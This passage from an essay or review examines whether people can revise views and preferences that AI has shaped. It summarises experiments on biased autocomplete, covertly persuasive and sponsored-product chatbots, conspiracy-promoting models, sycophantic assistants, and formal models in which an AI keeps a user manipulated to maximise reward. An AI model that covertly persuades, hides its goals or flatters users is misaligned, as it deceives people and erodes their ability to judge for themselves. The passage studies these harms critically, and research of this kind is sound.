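Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers later tested whether telling people about the bias would help. Dolan (2026) describes their two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group received AI suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a control group had no help. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of the group that received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of the control group. The list had a weaker effect, so learning new arguments is unlikely to explain the whole shift. About 30% of the people who received suggestions accepted none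 of them, and their attitudes shifted too.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured their attitudes weeks earlier, so they could see how far each person's views moved. People who used the biased assistant moved towards its position, and the control group did not. Most of those who saw biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking.

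The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says of the warnings that "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

This result counts against relying on disclosure alone, particularly because telling people afterwards did not help. A fairly simple explanation is that someone who learns the assistant was biased has a reason to distrust its suggestions, but she has just written an essay that seems to express her own thoughts. If she believes the assistant never influenced her, she will see nothing to revise. As Dolan describes them, the warnings pointed out the bias but gave no arguments for the other side. The experiments also ended soon after the writing did, so they cannot show whether people would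 have reconsidered after a few days or whether the shift would have worn off anyway.

### Warnings and corrections in conversation

People who argue with a chatbot can at least see that its arguments aren't their own. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested two kinds of disclosure on 1,500 British adults, who each talked with a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. Support for the chatbot's position rose about as much with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated (13.1 points on a 100-point scale) as with no disclosure (12.6 points). Nearly everyone in both groups already knew they were talking to an AI.

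A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they reported silently arguing back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. This warning worked, perhaps because it told people exactly what to watch for, whereas the writers in Williams-Ceci's experiment learned only that the suggestions leaned one way. But these people read the disclosure before the conversation, so it helped them resist a change. Someone who discovers the instructions a month later has to undo one, which may be harder.

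In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants each choose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and told participants afterwards. With the search engine, which listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote these books, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, but only 14.6% of that group reported any bias.

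Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the group. The researchers next revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or about one-seventh, in the groups that had talked to a persuading chatbot, and barely changed in the search group.

Some people revised their choice when they learned what had happened, but most did not. However, the second decision was between the book and a dollar. A person could resent the chatbot, wish she had picked another title, and still prefer a free novel to the money. To learn whether she had revised her preference for that book, the researchers would have had to let her choose from the whole catalogue again.

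The most encouraging results come from experiments that added a rebuttal. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of the model GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, so their impressions of it gave them little protection.

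The researchers then told the people in the first group that the AI had misled them, and gave them a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, the correction brought belief to about 3 points below the starting level.

On average, then, people could give up a belief that an AI had talked them into only minutes before. It is less clear that they did so by reviewing it themselves. The correction was another conversation with a persuasive AI, which may have moved people just as the first had, only in a better direction. In the fourth experiment, which partly addresses this objection, corrections reversed the effect of arguments for a conspiracy theory but left the effect of arguments against one intact. This difference would be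 hard to explain if people had simply followed whichever AI spoke last or recoiled from being misled. They seem to have responded at least partly to the content of what they were told.

The experiments also combined disclosure with rebuttal, so they don't show which of the two caused the effect. The failed debriefing in Williams-Ceci's experiment suggests that rebuttal matters more. But beliefs about conspiracies may behave differently from attitudes to the death penalty, which involve questions of value that fact-checking can't settle.

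### How long persuasion by AI lasts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The conversations with AI lasted nine minutes on average. In one experiment, the researchers contacted people again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o on their views remained.

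*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a newer set of experiments with a much longer follow-up, compared AI systems with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people gave their views on the same issues. AI had initially moved these people by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points remained. The human persuaders had moved people by 7.3 points, and the remaining 0.4 points could not be distinguished from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months.

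There is less evidence about false beliefs outside politics. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments with 472 and 1,042 participants in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events. One to two months later, participants also believed less in other conspiracy theories, though only in some analyses.

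Most of the effect of a single political conversation therefore wears off within a year. But an average of 1.9 points could mean that everyone kept a small part of the change, or that most people went back to their old views while a few kept all of it. The worry that people get stuck with a changed view is mainly about the second possibility. A conversation of a few minutes is also far less exposure than Ruth's seven months, in which the assistant could reinforce each shift before it faded.

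### A lasting view may still be open to revision

Suppose the assistant gave Ruth accurate figures on how often vets suffer serious injuries. If she still believes them ten years later, that isn't evidence that she can no longer change her mind. She may have kept the belief because she never came across a good reason to give it up. Luther's faith would look just as permanent in a follow-up survey.

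The fact that a view fades doesn't prove that the person could revise it either. People who drift back towards their old opinion may have forgotten the conversation, or returned to friends and newspapers that support that opinion, without judging anything for themselves. And a view that disappears within a year could have been impossible to change while it lasted, and it could have lasted long enough for someone to vote or quit a job because of it.

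Whether a view is revisable depends on how people would respond to a good reason to reconsider it, so researchers can test this only by giving them such a reason. A follow-up survey instead measures how long the view lasts when researchers leave people alone.

It would help to know whether the lasting changes rest on good reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in their 2026 conversations and found that the number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also very poor at spotting a persuader's false claims. Some people who still hold a changed view ten months later may hold it because of a sound argument, and others because of a false statistic they have never checked. The survey doesn't distinguish these two groups, but if people can revise their views, the groups should respond differently when shown which claims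 were false.

### An experiment on revision itself

A full test would use AI to change people's views, wait, tell them about the influence, give them evidence against the new view, and compare them with people who reached the same view without AI. No experiment described here does all of this. Costello and colleagues come closest, but they corrected people immediately and had no comparison group whose belief came from another source. Waiting would have been unethical, because it would have left people believing a false conspiracy theory for months. Researchers could avoid this problem by using policy questions on which informed people disagree.

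Such an experiment might have five steps:

1. The researchers measure people's views several weeks in advance, so that nobody has to rely on memory of what she used to think.
2. They assign people at random to a conversation with a persuasive AI, a conversation with a persuasive human, or a chat about something else.
3. They wait a month and measure the views again.
4. They tell a random half of the people who talked to a persuader what that persuader was trying to do and how. Separately, they give a random third of everyone strong evidence against the position, a third weak evidence, and a third none.
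5. They measure the views immediately and once more a month later.

If the AI persuaded people more than the humans did, the two groups would no longer hold the same view, which could explain any later difference between them. Comparing only people who ended up with the same opinion would not solve this, because a stronger persuader also wins over people who are harder to move, and they may differ in other ways. In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI limited to messages of human length, sent at human speed, was almost exactly as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. A better solution may be to use those two kinds of persuader, which would give groups with similar average views but different histories.

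The main result would be how far strong evidence moves each group. Let *N* be a group's average support for the position when it receives no counter-evidence, and *S* its average support when it receives strong counter-evidence. The group's revision is then

*R* = *N* − *S*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that support stands at 56 in both groups after a month if nobody challenges it. Strong evidence lowers it to 48 among people persuaded by a human, so *R* is 8, but only to 53 among people persuaded by the AI, so *R* is 3. That would be good evidence that views are harder to revise when they come from an AI. If *R* were 8 in both groups, the AI would have made views no harder to revise than the human did, although both kinds of persuasion might still have made people more resistant than before. The group that only chatted about something else would help check this by showing how far the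 same evidence moves people whom nobody has tried to persuade.

Including weak evidence matters because an AI might make people easier to sway rather than more stubborn. Someone who reviews a view soundly should change it a good deal when the evidence is strong and hardly at all when it is weak. The researchers should also have people write the evidence and present it as plain text. Otherwise the experiment would have the same problem as the corrective conversations, in which one AI may simply have out-argued another.

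Comparing people who learned about the persuader with people who did not would separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of evidence. Disclosure alone should not always change a view. If the AI gave Ruth accurate injury figures, learning that it wanted to persuade her is a reason to check them, but she can reasonably keep her view once she has. A low rate of revision after disclosure is therefore worrying only if the rate stays low when people also see that the arguments were bad.

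The experiment would have to be large. With 2,782 people returning, Hackenburg and colleagues could measure the lasting effect of AI only to within about 1.5 points either way, and comparing how two groups respond to evidence would require more precision. The experiment should also include people who came to hold the view over years of ordinary life, which is what most people mean by reaching it without AI. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to that group, and its members will often have more reasons for their view than someone who talked about it for ten minutes, so if they revised it less, that might only be because they knew more about the subject.

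Even a clear result would apply only to opinions about policy that changed in one sitting. To learn about cases like Ruth's, researchers would need to follow people who already confide in an assistant, vary how it responds to them over several months, and then offer them good reasons to reconsider. Some participants would also have to weigh those reasons without the assistant, since a person who always works through her doubts with it may handle them very differently alone.

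## Whether AI use weakens the skills that revision needs

Someone could reconsider one view when researchers give her good evidence against it and still be getting worse at reconsidering her views in general. Ruth might rethink her wish to leave veterinary work only because an old friend presses her, since she has stopped asking herself such questions. An assistant could also change what she wants without weakening her ability to revise it, for example by talking her out of her career through months of hard argument that sharpened her thinking. Or it could weaken that ability without changing any of her views, by doing more and more of her thinking for her.

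Meyers's seven groups of skills are places to look for a change, but the studies below cover some much better than others. The studies mostly record what people say during a conversation or decide soon afterwards, which is only indirect evidence of what those people could do alone.

### Steering a choice or building a skill

Research on public policy offers a useful standard. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) distinguishes two ways to help people choose well without force or payment. A nudge steers people in a particular direction but leaves them free to choose otherwise, as when an employer enrols new staff in a pension unless they opt out. A boost builds a competence that people can use for their own ends. If the employer drops automatic enrolment, many new staff will probably put off joining, whereas a boost should last after the teaching ends because people keep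 the skill.

Suppose Ruth, a vet, takes an online test for burnout and gets a positive result. In this invented example, one vet in ten has burnout, and the test flags 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. Many people would conclude that Ruth probably has burnout. A well-known boost teaches people to work with counts instead of percentages. Of 1,000 vets, 100 have burnout, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 vets with a positive result have burnout, which is about 31%. An assistant that only gives Ruth this figure corrects one belief, but if it teaches her the method, she can use it to interpret a dog's blood test next year or to check what the assistant tells her about burnout.

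Boosting makes sense only if people can learn to decide better. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills*, research supports the premise that people can make much better decisions than is commonly thought.

By this standard, a good result would be that after months of using an assistant, people can question their preferences without it at least as well as similar people who never had one. How well they do with its help is not enough to show this. Suppose Ruth could think of two other careers by herself and considers six with the assistant, which improves her decision this year. If she can think of four by herself next year, the assistant has also strengthened her imagination, but if she can think of only one, it has weakened it.

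Losing the skills of revision seems to matter even if the assistant is always available. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on their values. On their view, someone who forgets how to steer by the stars but gains GPS has lost a skill without losing any power over her life. But people do seem to need the skills of revision for these purposes. GPS also doesn't give people their destinations, whereas Ruth's wish to leave grew in conversations with her assistant, so she needs some way to check that wish without depending on the assistant.

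Coding and schoolwork offer only a limited analogy. A student might write better essays with an assistant and worse ones without it, and a teacher could find this out by setting an exam. But there is no mark scheme for deciding whether Ruth should remain a vet. The student might also get worse at writing essays while still questioning her life as carefully as before.

### Knowing what one values

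Sharma and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on self-understanding. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using a tool that finds patterns without researchers reading individual transcripts. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". In a validation test, more than 95% of the second model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" would meet it whether the human had chosen "mild", "moderate" or "severe".

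They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. By "values" they mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences. Anthropic's summary of the research gives an example close to Ruth's case, in which someone deciding whether to quit a job begins to give more weight to job titles or pay than to things she actually values more, such as creative fulfilment.

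A transcript seldom shows what a person's own values are, so the researchers rated the potential for distortion rather than actual distortion. For value judgments, this potential arises when a user relies on the AI to answer moral questions or to work out what her own values are. The rating is "none" if the AI helps her clarify her values and offers several perspectives. It is "moderate" if she regularly relies on the AI to judge right and wrong, for instance by asking whether she is a good person, and "severe" if she systematically leaves moral judgment to it.

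According to Anthropic, about one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential to distort the user's value judgments, and about one in 210 had moderate potential. In nearly all of these 7,883 conversations, users asked for the AI's verdict, and few argued with it. In one group of severe cases, the AI told people over dozens or hundreds of messages that their partners were toxic or manipulative and that they should leave. Personal topics carried much more risk than technical ones. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions.

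The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user's regret. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, including people who sent a message the AI had drafted and then felt that "it wasn't me". They found no cases of distorted value judgments. This is only slightly reassuring, as Sharma and colleagues recognise, because the method detects a distortion only if the person notices it and mentions it in the same conversation. It would miss a case like that of Professor Beth, the philosopher whose values the brainwashers replaced, who would not have noticed a problem.

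The definition also makes it hard to tell distortion from revision. If a judgment counts as inauthentic because it departs from the values a person holds, someone who changes her values for good reasons may seem to have had them distorted. If Ruth came to care less about self-sacrifice through her conversations, a classifier reading only one of them could not distinguish a well-reasoned change from a distortion.

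The four-level scale is more useful here than the definition because it tracks who does the judging. It can show that a person did not use her own judgment in one conversation, but not that she has lost the ability to use it. Sharma and colleagues state that their concept concerns outcomes rather than capacities. A man who asks Claude whether he was wrong to miss his sister's wedding, for example, may have been thinking it over all week and want one more opinion.

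Usage logs also cannot show what caused the pattern. People who ask an AI for moral verdicts might otherwise have asked a parent, and people in a crisis may rely on whoever is available. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from changes in the AI models, users' behaviour, or who chose to leave a rating. The scale also records only risks, so a conversation that greatly helped someone understand herself gets the same "none" rating as one about spreadsheets.

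Other research on AI and self-understanding is scattered. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers, groups the risks that researchers describe into four areas, including autonomy and identity, but this grouping does not show how often the risks occur. The review's background history describes how fitness and mood trackers were supposed to reveal people's "true self" but often made them anxious and self-critical instead. This is a mild warning that more information about oneself does not automatically bring more self-understanding.

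### Asking other people and hearing their side

Experiments can show causes, and the best experimental evidence concerns AI that flatters people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then asked 800 Americans to talk with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The AI endorsed the actions of half the participants and disapproved of the other half's.

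Those who received endorsement felt more in the right afterwards, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may help explain the difference.

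Participants who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but flattery influenced both groups about equally. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Someone who consults an AI for an outside opinion may therefore be most influenced by flattery when she thinks the opinion is objective.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that flattery can undermine people's "capacity for self-correction". Their results don't establish this, because they measured people's judgment of only one dispute, immediately after one exchange. A participant who felt blameless after the chat might have reconsidered later that day. The experiments also had no neutral AI for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore have arisen because disapproval made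 people more contrite.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral AI. It presented several perspectives, and a second step removed any affirming language from its responses. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The two sets of results are compatible, because a person may feel more justified after flattery than after criticism without becoming worse at seeing the other side.

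Flattery may have more effect on people's habit of consulting one another. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering or neutral AI and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the flattering AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, about a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation.

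A three-week follow-up study included 1,364 Americans. Most had twelve conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group had none. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering AI than among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 rather than 5.70 out of seven, though they spent just as much time with other people.

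This matters because other people often prompt revision. If Ruth feels she has already talked the matter through, she may never ask the nurse who remembers her old complaints. She would then be less likely to hear a serious challenge to her wish to leave, even though all her own skills could be intact.

Three weeks is too short to show where such a habit leads, and the appeal of easy sympathy might wear off by the third month. Unlike Ruth's assistant, the AI in this experiment also kept no memory of earlier conversations, and memory might make the effect stronger.

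### Weighing advice

People act on what AI tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the AI personal information about the participant raised the first figure from 73.6% to 77.7%.

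Higher stakes did not clearly make people more cautious. More than 60% followed advice that an AI grader had classed as high-stakes because it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Of people with very severe problems, 62% followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that users may not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences.

These figures do not show that people stopped reasoning. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful advice, which would have appeared in fewer than one message in a thousand, so participants were mostly deciding whether to follow reasonable suggestions. People who think hard about such suggestions will often follow them. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have misremembered or exaggerated to please the researchers. The high figure in the control group suggests that many people will say they followed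 advice even after a chat about gardening.

A better test of reasoning is whether people respond to the quality of the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI, cites an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the badly justified advice. This suggests that people examine at least some of what they hear, though a poor argument may be easier to notice than a well-presented falsehood.

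Even the combined evidence describes people's reasoning at only one moment, so it doesn't show whether a year of taking good advice makes someone quicker to spot bad advice or less inclined to check. Ruth might learn to lay out costs and benefits the way the assistant does, or she might stop reading its reasons after forty sound suggestions.

### Imagining alternatives and resisting pressure

None of these studies measured whether people became better or worse at thinking of alternatives by themselves. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which could mean the AI showed them options they had missed. The finding is only a correlation, and it concerns options the AI supplied.

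Some of the Claude conversations hint at the opposite. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked for complete scripts and plans, came back for instructions at each step, and in a few cases said they could not think for themselves. Severe cases of this kind of delegation occurred in about one conversation in 6,000. But a user who says she cannot think for herself may have turned to the AI because she was exhausted, ill or grieving. If the AI helps her through a bad month, she may recover her imagination sooner than she would have alone.

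The skill of resisting pressure is even harder to judge from these results. For Meyers, it means holding to a preference one has examined. People whom an AI had flattered were less willing to apologise, but they had mostly been told they were right, so their firmness may not show this skill. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the challenging AI left people less certain of their views than the flattering one did. That could be useful practice in hearing objections, or it could teach people to give way. Researchers could find out by later pressing both groups with a mix of good and bad arguments. People with the skill would yield more often to the good ones.

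### Testing people without the assistant

The three-week experiment also partly tested whether any effect remains after the conversations end. Before and after it, participants completed surveys measuring their intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to accept that they might be wrong. If flattery quickly eroded this readiness, people who used the flattering AI should have scored lower at the end than those who used the neutral one. The difference was one-hundredth of a standard deviation, which makes a large effect unlikely.

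This is evidence against rapid damage, and it is more relevant to the general capacity for revision than a change in one opinion would be. But a survey of humility doesn't test reflection, because someone can sincerely describe herself as open-minded and still fail to notice a reason to change her plans. The comparison is also between two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether using either weakens people's skills relative to using none.

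A stronger test would have participants reconsider one of their own decisions without the assistant, perhaps over a week or two. Judges who did not know which group each participant belonged to could count the alternatives she thought of, note whether she consulted anyone who disagreed, and check whether she caught a flaw that the researchers had planted in an argument. The judges would not need to know what she ought to decide.

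How long any weakness lasted would also matter. Drivers who give up GPS may get lost for a week and then find their way well. If people reflected poorly on the first day without an assistant but normally a month later, they would have lost a habit that returns with practice. A lasting weakness would be more serious, particularly if people no longer saw any need to practise.

### Why good ratings are weak evidence

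People often seem pleased with AI even when it might be weakening something they value. In the sample of rated Claude conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering replies as better and were about 13% more willing to return to the AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

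Ratings were below average in the Claude conversations that showed signs of distorted values or actions. This is weak evidence that people change their minds once they see the consequences, because the researchers had identified many of these cases by the regret users expressed. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings, perhaps because they had not discovered the mistake.

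High ratings may also reflect a considered wish to hand some decisions over. Sharma and colleagues allow for this, and it would be presumptuous to treat every such wish as a failure of autonomy. Ruth may let the assistant plan her holidays because she would rather think about other things. She may also want sympathy rather than questions after putting down a dog she has treated for twelve years, and her high rating that evening would be sincere. But the company could learn little from that rating about whether she wants the same response every night for seven months, or whether she would still approve if she found that she had stopped asking for the nurse's opinion.

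## How an AI system could preserve revisability

Ruth's ratings cannot tell a company whether its assistant is leaving her able to change her mind, so the company would need something else to aim at. It could start from what has to happen for her to revise a preference. Suppose she has good reason to drop her wish to leave veterinary work. She must review the wish, judge soundly that she should drop it, and carry out that judgement. As an illustration, which comes from no published model, the chance that she does all this is

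*P* = *r* × *j* × *c*.

Here *r* is the chance that she reviews the wish, *j* is the chance that she judges soundly if she reviews it, and *c* is the chance that she carries out the judgement once she has made it. Weimer's two steps become three because a rational review involves both reviewing the wish and judging it soundly.

With invented values of 0.5 for *r*, 0.8 for *j* and 0.9 for *c*, *P* is 0.36. Now suppose the assistant makes Ruth's evenings so comfortable that she seldom asks herself what she wants. If this lowers *r* to 0.1 and changes nothing else, *P* falls to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072, a fifth of what it was. The company could still truthfully say that Ruth is as free as ever to change course once she decides to. Even if she were certain to act on her decision, so that *c* was 1, *P* would rise only to 0.08.

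If Ruth had the same chance of revising her wish each month, she would wait just under three months on average when *P* is 0.36 and nearly fourteen when it is 0.072. By then she might have sold her half of the practice. The real wait could be even longer, because someone who has not questioned a wish for six months is probably less likely to question it in the seventh.

A high *P* is not enough, because it counts only the changes Ruth ought to make. An assistant could raise *r* by making her doubt everything, including preferences she has good reason to keep.

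### A change that only the AI can reverse

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward. Its aim is to maximise total reward, and the rule for scoring each step never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that the rule is fixed, because the people whose preferences it represents can change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has five parts:

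- *S* is the set of states the world can be in, and *s*(*t*) is its state at step *t*.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions the AI can take, and *a*(*t*) is the action it takes at step *t*.
- *T* gives the probability of each new pair *s*(*t*+1) and θ(*t*+1), given *s*(*t*), θ(*t*) and *a*(*t*). The AI's action can therefore change the person as well as the world.
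- *R*(θ) is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ. It scores a step by the state the world was in, what the AI did, and the state that followed.

The same step can now receive different scores from different versions of the same person. The designer has to decide whose score counts.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Only Bob's mind changes, so the world has a single state. His scores are:

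| Bob's current state | AI shows conspiracy content | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives each step at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward, and argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly use something like it. Bob starts in his natural state. Over *H* steps, doing nothing scores 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy content every time scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, totalling 100*H* − 200. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but conspiracy content scores higher over three (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100).

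Bob would return to his natural state if the AI did nothing for a single step. But he would still be a conspiracy theorist during that step and would score it at −100, so the AI never chooses to do nothing. Bob therefore stays a conspiracy theorist to the end, even though the change in him is completely reversible.

Bob cannot reverse the change himself, because the set *A* contains only the AI's actions. An engineer who checked whether Bob's old state could still be reached would find that it could, but this would not show whether Bob could revise his preferences. The engineer would have to check whether Bob could return to that state by reviewing his beliefs. An off switch would help, but Bob would also need a reason to use it, and in his present state he loves what he is seeing.

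The numbers do not show that the influence is bad, because Carroll and colleagues use the same ones in their example of Diana. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while she is tired and approves of once she has energy. Many people would be happier about the trainer than about the conspiracy content. If revisability explains why, the explanation must rest on facts the model leaves out, such as whether Diana can still decide to take an evening off and whether Bob still hears from anyone who disagrees with him.

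### Whose evaluation should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of AI alignment with someone whose preferences change. The table shows how an AI would treat Bob under each notion if he began in his natural state. It assumes the AI plans over at least three steps, except under myopic reward, which considers one step at a time.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does | Main weakness |
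|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Shows the content | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up | Shows the content | Ignores everything he thought earlier |
| Initial reward | Bob as he starts | Nothing | Can lock in his starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have become without the AI | Nothing | Cannot aim for anything better than that |
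| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, provided the AI does not alter how he changes | Nothing | Often leaves the AI nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, for one step | Nothing | Misses long-term effects |
| Privileged reward | The version of Bob the designer considers right | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may fare worse than if the AI did nothing | Nothing | Disagreement between versions can rule out all action |

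Doing nothing seems right for Bob, but most of the objectives that would lead an AI to do nothing in his case fail in others. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, an AI maximising initial reward would keep him one, and would pull him back if he recovered by chance. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI maximising initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became, because it would judge his life by the ambition he started with. An AI maximising natural shifts reward would do the same, since Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet without the AI's influence.

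Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid these results by being extremely cautious. In most of the paper's examples, constrained real-time reward requires the AI to do nothing. That would be a poor rule for a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is impractically cautious, and that there may be no neat solution.

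Revisability might help because it does not require the designer to pick one version of Derek. The AI could support his ambition as long as the unhappy poet could notice his unhappiness, think about it and stop. This would not settle how hard the AI should encourage him, but it would limit the damage if encouraging him turned out to be a mistake. Carroll and colleagues observe that their formalism cannot directly express what people think about being influenced, and suggest that adding this might capture autonomy better.

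### Limits on how an AI may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that AI systems will shape what people want and try to specify which kinds of shaping are acceptable. In their proposal, the AI tries to improve a person's estimated well-being within five constraints. One, inner coherence, limits conflict among the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. The other four concern revision more directly.

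*Reflective endorsement* requires that the person not regret too much of what happened. Let τ be the whole course of events, including how she changed, and let θ(end) be her cognitive state when it is over. The constraint is

*D*(τ; θ(end)) ≤ ε,

where *D* measures how dissatisfied she is with τ when she looks back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. The weak point is θ(end), because the AI may have shaped the person who does the looking back. Bob the conspiracy theorist is delighted with his history, and so is Professor Beth once the brainwashers have finished with her. Kanwal and Tran mention asking over a longer period instead of at a single moment. This would help if the influence wore off in the meantime, but the AI in Bob's case never stops.

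*Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast the AI may move someone. It compares her with how she would have developed under a baseline, such as no AI at all or, in education, a human tutor. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at step *t* between her average expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline. The AI must then satisfy both

Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*end*) ≤ *B*,

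where δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time and *B* is a total budget for influence.

Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes. Suppose that without an assistant, Ruth's desire to leave would be 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. If an assistant has an even chance of lowering it to 0 or raising it to 60, the average is still 30 and Δ is zero, even though the assistant is certain to change her desire by 30 points. A designer could fix this by comparing the whole range of outcomes.

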